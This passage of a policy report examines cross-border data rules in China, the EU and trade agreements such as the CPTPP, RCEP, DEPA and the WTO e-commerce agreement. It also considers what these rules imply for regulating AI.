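Three laws put this position into effect. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 ranks data by its importance to the state and bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

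The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, looks more European. It gives individuals rights over their data, and companies can send that data abroad by three main routes: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, a standard contract, or certification.

In practice the system proved hard to use. The category of important data was so vague that companies could not tell whether they held any, and many routine transfers needed official approval. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration eased the rules. Companies no longer have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told them so or published a notice. Transfers needed for a hotel booking, a cross-border purchase or the management of foreign staff became exempt from the three procedures, and free-trade zones may draw up lists of the data that still needs them. For other personal data, the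 procedure depends on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the year:

| Ordinary personal data | Sensitive personal data | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 100,000 people | none | none |
| 100,000 to 1 million | fewer than 10,000 people | standard contract or certification |
| more than 1 million | 10,000 or more | security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure and companies exporting important data still need the assessment whatever the number. The easing helps small exporters most, but the Cyberspace Administration, which granted it, can withdraw it, and no treaty obliges China to keep it.

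The security argument has an obvious weakness because the state that defines the threat also wants access to the data. Storing data in China keeps it from foreign agencies but puts it within reach of Chinese ones, and an independent court is unlikely to overrule a security decision for a company. European regulators raise this point when data moves from Europe to China.

### Data between Europe and China

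The European Commission has not found Chinese law adequate, so European companies that send personal data to China normally rely on standard contracts and have to assess what Chinese authorities could do with the data. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly because the company had let staff in China view European users' data remotely without showing that the data had equivalent protection there. The Irish regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok said it would appeal.

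No EU law requires TikTok to store data in Europe. But a company that is not allowed to let its Chinese staff see European data has to keep that data outside China, which comes close to localisation with respect to China.

European companies in China, by contrast, complain that they cannot get industrial data out of the country. In August 2024 the Commission and the Chinese government set up a forum to discuss such transfers of non-personal data. The forum deals with practical obstacles and does not change either side's law.

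### One hospital law under three treaties

Country A's hypothetical law, which requires patient records to be kept on servers inside A, shows how much depends on the exceptions. In this example, the law applies to private hospitals, country B challenges it, and A first cites patient privacy as its reason.

Under the CPTPP, A has broken the ban on data localisation, so a panel of arbitrators applies the necessity test. A loses if a milder measure, such as encryption, would protect patients equally well.

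Suppose that A and B have a treaty with the wording the EU agreed with Australia. A has again broken a ban on localisation, but B can no longer win by pointing to encryption. B has to argue that the localisation law does not really protect privacy, or that A's law offers no general route for sending personal data abroad. A is probably safe if hospitals may send a copy of the records to a foreign specialist under a standard contract, but the outcome is less certain if the records may never leave. According to the EDPS, the equivalent Korean clause can be read as allowing a strict rule for some data, as long as the country's privacy law lets other data leave under general conditions.

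The EU's 2025 regulation on health data allows member states, under certain conditions, to require hospitals and other providers to store within the EU the records they use for treatment.

Under RCEP, a country that restricts data decides whether its law is necessary. Another member can still argue that the law is disguised protectionism, but only in consultations and before the joint committee, because no panel will hear the case.

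If A says instead that foreign spies might use the records to blackmail officials, the results change:

| Treaty | Reason given: privacy | Reason given: national security |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | a panel decides whether the law is necessary | A decides |
| EU–Australia text | A chooses the safeguard; a panel checks the conditions | A decides what is necessary, but only in listed situations |
| RCEP | A decides; B may object but has no panel | A decides; B may not dispute it |

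Calling A's law a security measure rather than a privacy measure makes the most difference under the CPTPP. The treaty's security exception covers whatever a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests and doesn't list the situations that qualify. A could therefore largely apply the security test itself, whereas it might well fail the privacy test. *The Australia-EU FTA Data Flows Obligations and Exceptions* points out that the EU–Australia security exception closely follows the WTO's. The WTO exception also lets the government judge necessity, but only for matters such as arms, nuclear materials and emergencies in international relations, and a WTO panel held in 2019 that it could check whether such an emergency existed. Restrictions on hospital records would be hard to fit into those categories in peacetime. A would do better to defend its law as a privacy measure under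 the EU–Australia agreement and as a security measure under the CPTPP.

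## Whether the rules are fragmenting, and how states could coordinate

Burri has become somewhat more hopeful about digital trade rules since 2022. That year, in *Approaches to Digital Trade and Data Flow Regulation Across Jurisdictions*, she called the emerging data governance regime "deeply fragmented". In 2023 she wrote that trade agreements were creating a new framework for the data economy, "albeit fragmented". In 2024 she and colleagues used the TAPED dataset to show that patterns of convergence had "slowly started to emerge", although commitments remained shallow. In 2025 she and colleagues left open whether digital economy agreements reduce the fragmentation or make it worse.

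How much convergence there is depends on the clause. The 2024 study covers 432 agreements:

| Clause | Agreements that contain it | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | 145 | 41 |
| Paperless trading | 107 | 19 |
| Automated customs procedures or data exchange | 106 | 26 |
| Data flows | 49 | 30 |
| Data localisation | 32 | 30 |
| Source code | 23 | 22 |

Governments agree widely on practical matters but seldom make binding commitments on them. Most clauses on paperless trading only encourage customs offices to accept electronic forms. By the end of 2021, participants in the WTO talks had also found common ground on electronic signatures, electronic contracts and spam.

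Clauses on data flows, localisation and source code are rarer and mostly binding, but governments accept them largely because they come with exceptions. Burri and colleagues see some convergence between the American and European models on source code, though the EU still adds several exceptions. More treaties now require a data protection law and mention international standards, but governments have not agreed on how strict the law must be. They are even further from agreement on security, since many treaties let each government judge its own security needs.

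The language of sovereignty makes agreement harder. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, points out that governments invoke data sovereignty for aims as different as information security, privacy and national development, and that the term's ambiguity often hides which aim they are pursuing. A negotiator can offer better safeguards to a government that worries about privacy, but those safeguards will not satisfy a government that wants to build up its own cloud industry.

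### Similar treaties, different laws

Domestic laws can diverge even as treaty clauses converge, and a dataset of treaties will not show this. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2023), in *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination*, argue that differing laws can split the digital economy even if no government treats foreign companies worse than domestic ones. They recorded more than 2,500 policy developments affecting the digital economy between 2020 and 2022.

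Laws on data breaches are one of their examples. Suppose a retailer that sells in ten countries loses its customers' records. Each country requires the retailer to report the breach by a different deadline. None of these laws discriminates against foreign companies, since local retailers face the same deadline, but only the international retailer has to meet all ten. A large company can hire lawyers to handle this, while a small one may decide to sell in fewer countries.

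WTO law offers little help because its main principles forbid discrimination but provide no way to reconcile laws that differ without discriminating. Evenett and colleagues find the same weakness in digital trade agreements, which mostly restate those principles in open-ended language and add broad exceptions. They also warn that the agreements could create blocs, because nothing ensures that they are compatible with one another.

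Their evidence on costs is thinner than their legal argument. They cite a British government forecast for one online content bill, made before it became law, that it would cost the platforms with the highest reach and risk 7.5 per cent of turnover, and other platforms 1.9 per cent. They also mention companies that threatened to leave a market or announced they would shut down servers there. These examples show that regulation can be expensive, but they do not separate the cost of regulation from the cost of differences between regulations.

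*The Effectiveness of Digital Trade Agreements*, a 2025 legal study in the *Journal of World Trade*, reaches a similar conclusion. It examines how the United States, the EU and China word their agreements, and finds that all three avoid rules on data flows, localisation and source code that would significantly affect their own laws. If so, a binding clause may only record what a government already does. The study infers this from the wording, so it cannot show whether a treaty ever stopped a government from passing a law it wanted.

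Both works weaken the 2024 finding of convergence without contradicting it. Governments are copying each other's treaty language, but that language mostly does not change their laws.

### What fragmentation would cost

The OECD and the WTO tried to put a price on different ways of regulating data in a 2025 report, whose results appear in Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*. They used trade statistics to estimate how much stricter data rules raise the cost of exporting. They also sent companies a questionnaire, in which firms put the increase in their data management costs at between 9.5 and 19.5 per cent, depending on how strict the rules were. The same firms thought that safeguards raised sales by about 13 per cent, because customers trusted them more. The economists then fed these effects into the WTO's model of the world economy:

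| If every country… | Exports | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| removed its rules on data flows | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| let data flow under general safeguards | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| required case-by-case approval for transfers to rival blocs | −1.8% | −0.9% |
| required case-by-case approval for all transfers | −8.5% | −4.5% |
| required local storage but let data flow | +0.2% | about 0 |
| required local storage and blocked transfers | −8.5% | −4.6% |

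General safeguards include the GDPR's standard contracts, so the best result in the model looks more like European practice than like completely free data flow or a Chinese security assessment.

However, this ranking depends on the assumption that safeguards build trust and so make customers more willing to buy. Without that effect, removing all the rules would only cut companies' costs, and the model would presumably show a gain. The trust figure is also the weakest number in the exercise. It comes from companies' guesses about their own sales, and so few of them answered that the economists had to use one global average. Andrenelli and colleagues call the work "a first stab". The large losses from case-by-case approval are easier to believe, because higher costs alone would reduce trade.

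They also conclude that further fragmentation would cost relatively little, because the world is already fragmented, while integration would bring large benefits. Their figures support this only for a split into rival blocs. If every country instead required approval for every data transfer, the loss would be more than twice the gain from general safeguards.

The results on localisation are more useful for treaty drafting. Requiring companies to store data locally does almost no economic harm if the data can also leave the country, because nearly all the harm comes from blocking transfers. A treaty could therefore allow a rule that hospitals keep a copy of their records in the country and still prevent most of the harm. Maciel argues that having servers in a country does not by itself create a domestic digital industry, so governments should not expect much from the local copy either.

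### The WTO agreement without data rules

WTO negotiators agreed on a text by leaving out the rules on which the major powers disagree most. A group of members announced the talks in January 2019 and settled on an Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024. The agreement has no rules on data flows, localisation or source code, and the United States had already withdrawn its support for rules on all three.

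The remaining provisions mostly aim to make trade easier. The text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), requires customs authorities to put their forms online and normally to accept them electronically. A country may not reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic, unless its own law provides otherwise. Many other provisions only require the parties to "endeavour" to comply. The parties also promise each other not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, which partly replaces the lapsed WTO moratorium.

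The agreement does include a binding duty to protect personal data and an exception for data protection measures. At a London workshop in July 2025, Cornelia Furculita of the University of Speyer asked whether that exception is so broad that it could nullify more ambitious data rules that members might add later. Almada, Veale and colleagues (2025) summarise her talk in *A Future for Binding Law in Global Data Governance?*.

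Burri and colleagues call the agreement "DEA-minus", meaning that it covers less than digital economy agreements (DEAs) and binds governments less. They expect it to do little about fragmentation, so governments will still have to look for other forums. They do prefer it in one respect, because it gives developing countries more time and help to carry out their commitments than DEAs usually do.

Even this modest text is still outside the WTO's rulebook, because adding it requires a consensus of all members, including those that do not want to join. Its supporters sought that consensus in February and December 2025 and failed both times. At the ministerial conference in Cameroon on 28 March 2026, 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade decided to go ahead under interim arrangements. The agreement will take effect among those that accept it once 45 have done so, and its supporters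 will keep trying to bring it into the WTO. The EU and China are taking part, but the United States is not, as Kanth (2026) reports in *MC14*.

Opponents object to the procedure. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the talks, argues that WTO rules do not provide for an "interim arrangement" on this kind of matter. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the deal's status, while Singapore and China defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Under its text, the deal creates no rights or obligations for members that have not accepted it. This addresses the fear that outsiders will be bound, but not the complaint that a group is using the WTO's name and staff without everyone's consent.

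National approval is also slow. Switzerland opened a public consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. Ziegler puts the number of participants at 67.

### The DEPA and other digital economy agreements

Governments that want more than this have turned to digital economy agreements. The most influential is the 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Its 16 modules contain 65 provisions, compared with 18 in the CPTPP's digital chapter. They cover familiar subjects such as customs forms and data, but also digital identities, new technologies, small businesses and the inclusion of groups such as women and Indigenous peoples.

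A country that joins the DEPA has to accept all of it, but any government can copy individual modules into other treaties. South Korea completed its accession in May 2024, and Peru had largely finished negotiating by January 2026. Canada and China began the process in 2022.

Joining the DEPA has become more demanding for China. The agreement's 2023 protocol, in force since March 2024, lets parties take disputes about data flows and localisation to arbitration, which RCEP does not allow. China could still invoke the DEPA's exception for essential security, but it would have to defend its other restrictions in arbitration. Burri and colleagues thought the CPTPP's members were unlikely to admit China, partly because Chinese law and treaty practice differ so much from what that agreement requires. These differences are likely to slow China's entry into the DEPA.

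The DEPA was also among the first trade treaties with a clause on artificial intelligence. It encourages the parties to adopt ethical and governance frameworks for "trusted, safe and responsible" AI, but does not prescribe a framework or a minimum standard. The 2022 agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore is more detailed and calls for cooperation on bias, algorithmic transparency and technical standards. In late 2023, Burri and colleagues found that no AI clause in any trade agreement mentioned human rights.

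Burri and her co-authors take the EU's adoption of separate digital trade treaties in 2025 as proof that governments can cooperate on digital trade without agreeing on data governance. That seems a little generous, because the EU's treaties include few of the new subjects that make this format interesting. Its agreement with South Korea has no provisions on AI, digital identities or competition in digital markets, and its agreement with Singapore mentions some of these only as subjects for cooperation.

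Poorer countries are also joining digital trade agreements. African governments adopted a digital trade protocol in 2024, with binding annexes on subjects such as data transfers and source code. The ASEAN countries announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which would include Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, three of the world's least developed countries. Burri and her co-authors welcome both agreements because wealthy countries had negotiated almost all the earlier ones.

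The DEPA may conflict with WTO rules. WTO members normally have to offer all other members the advantages they give one of them. Free trade agreements are exempt only if they cover substantially all trade in goods or have substantial coverage of services. Burri and colleagues doubt that a treaty limited to digital trade qualifies. Most later agreements avoid this problem by amending or supplementing an existing free trade agreement.

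### Soft law and its critics

Most of the new clauses in digital economy agreements are soft law, which encourages cooperation without requiring it. Burri sees some advantages in this, since governments can take up a subject such as AI before they understand it well enough to write binding rules, and can adjust as the technology changes. Burri and colleagues add that soft commitments can become binding as governments learn more, citing the DEPA protocol. The protocol is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data clauses it made enforceable were already worded as binding, and three like-minded governments had agreed on them.

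Sylvia Chen, a trade specialist who spoke at the same London workshop as Burri, thinks soft law is too easy to discard. She cites the dispute over taxes on digital services. During Trump's first term, the United States responded to these taxes with trade investigations and tariffs. A non-binding OECD/G20 framework with 141 participating jurisdictions calmed the dispute for a while. At the start of his second term, Trump withdrew the United States from the framework, and he soon threatened to revive the tariff measures. Chen concludes that governments need formal agreements, which take longer to make but are harder to abandon.

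The USMCA supports her point about durability, since its data rules still bind the United States even though it declined to renew the agreement. Yet the US government no longer offers new commitments of that kind, so a binding treaty is not always available. Chen's argument is strongest where governments already agree on the substance and only need to make their agreement last, as with customs duties on downloads. Where they still disagree about what to regulate, they may only be able to agree on a soft clause.

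Soft law can also spread ideas without a treaty. At the workshop, Marco Almada of the University of Luxembourg argued that AI laws around the world share concepts, such as how they define risk, because their drafters drew on the same technical standards and non-binding recommendations. He calls the result a "regulatory monoculture", which suggests that this convergence is a danger as well as a success, since laws built on the same assumptions can all fail in the same way.

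### Mishra's proposals

Neha Mishra of the Geneva Graduate Institute would combine binding and soft rules. She considers a binding global treaty on data flows unlikely in the short term and recommends smaller steps (Mishra 2024, in *Digital Trade and Global Data Governance*). Governments would notify each other of laws that restrict data, so that companies and trading partners at least know the rules. They could also agree on a non-binding framework for data flows and settle the hardest disputes, especially over national security, through political talks instead of litigation.

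Her more ambitious idea is mutual recognition, in which a country treats a company certified under another country's rules as meeting its own rules. Trade agreements could link these certificates to market access. Evenett and colleagues also favour mutual recognition, along with rules for digital services modelled on the WTO's agreement on technical standards for goods, which requires governments to base their requirements on international standards where these exist. Unlike a ban on discrimination, either approach would address the retailer's ten deadlines.

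Mishra develops these ideas in a book that Burri (2025) reviewed in *Data governance and international trade law: exploring paths towards convergence*. The review presents Mishra's proposals as concrete ways to align trade law with data governance. They also fit Burri's preference for mixing hard and soft law.

The main obstacle is a lack of trust. A European regulator will not accept a certificate from a country whose security services can read the data. Mutual recognition therefore works best between countries with similar laws, and will help least between China and the EU. Notification requires less trust and could include all three powers.

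### What this means for rules on AI

Trade treaties are good at a few things that AI rules also need to do: forbidding discrimination against foreign suppliers, requiring governments to publish their rules, and pointing regulators to common technical standards. Burri and her co-authors expect these treaties to cover more and more of the data economy, including matters beyond trade.

They are less suited to deciding how safe or fair an AI system has to be. Burri and colleagues accept that binding commitments on some issues are still impossible or premature. They also worry about who takes part. In late 2023, only five of the 90 governments in the WTO talks were from least developed countries, and many of those outside the talks wanted to understand digital trade before committing to rules on it. Mishra also wants companies, technical bodies and civil society involved, because private and multistakeholder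 groups set many of the important standards.

In existing treaties, the clauses that encourage responsible AI are soft, while those that stop governments from demanding source code are nearly all binding, and at least six agreements extend them to algorithms. A government that signs both kinds therefore accepts firm limits on what it can demand from AI companies but makes only a vague commitment to require anything of them.

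Suppose a country requires foreign makers of AI tools that read hospital scans to hand over their source code before selling the tools there. Under the USMCA, a regulator may demand code for a specific investigation, but the country would need an exception to demand it from every seller. The DEPA's AI clause would not specify what the country should test instead. A mutual recognition treaty could let makers submit a safety audit from their home country. Trade negotiators can write the duty to accept such audits, but the importing country's medical regulators would have to judge whether the foreign auditors are good enough.
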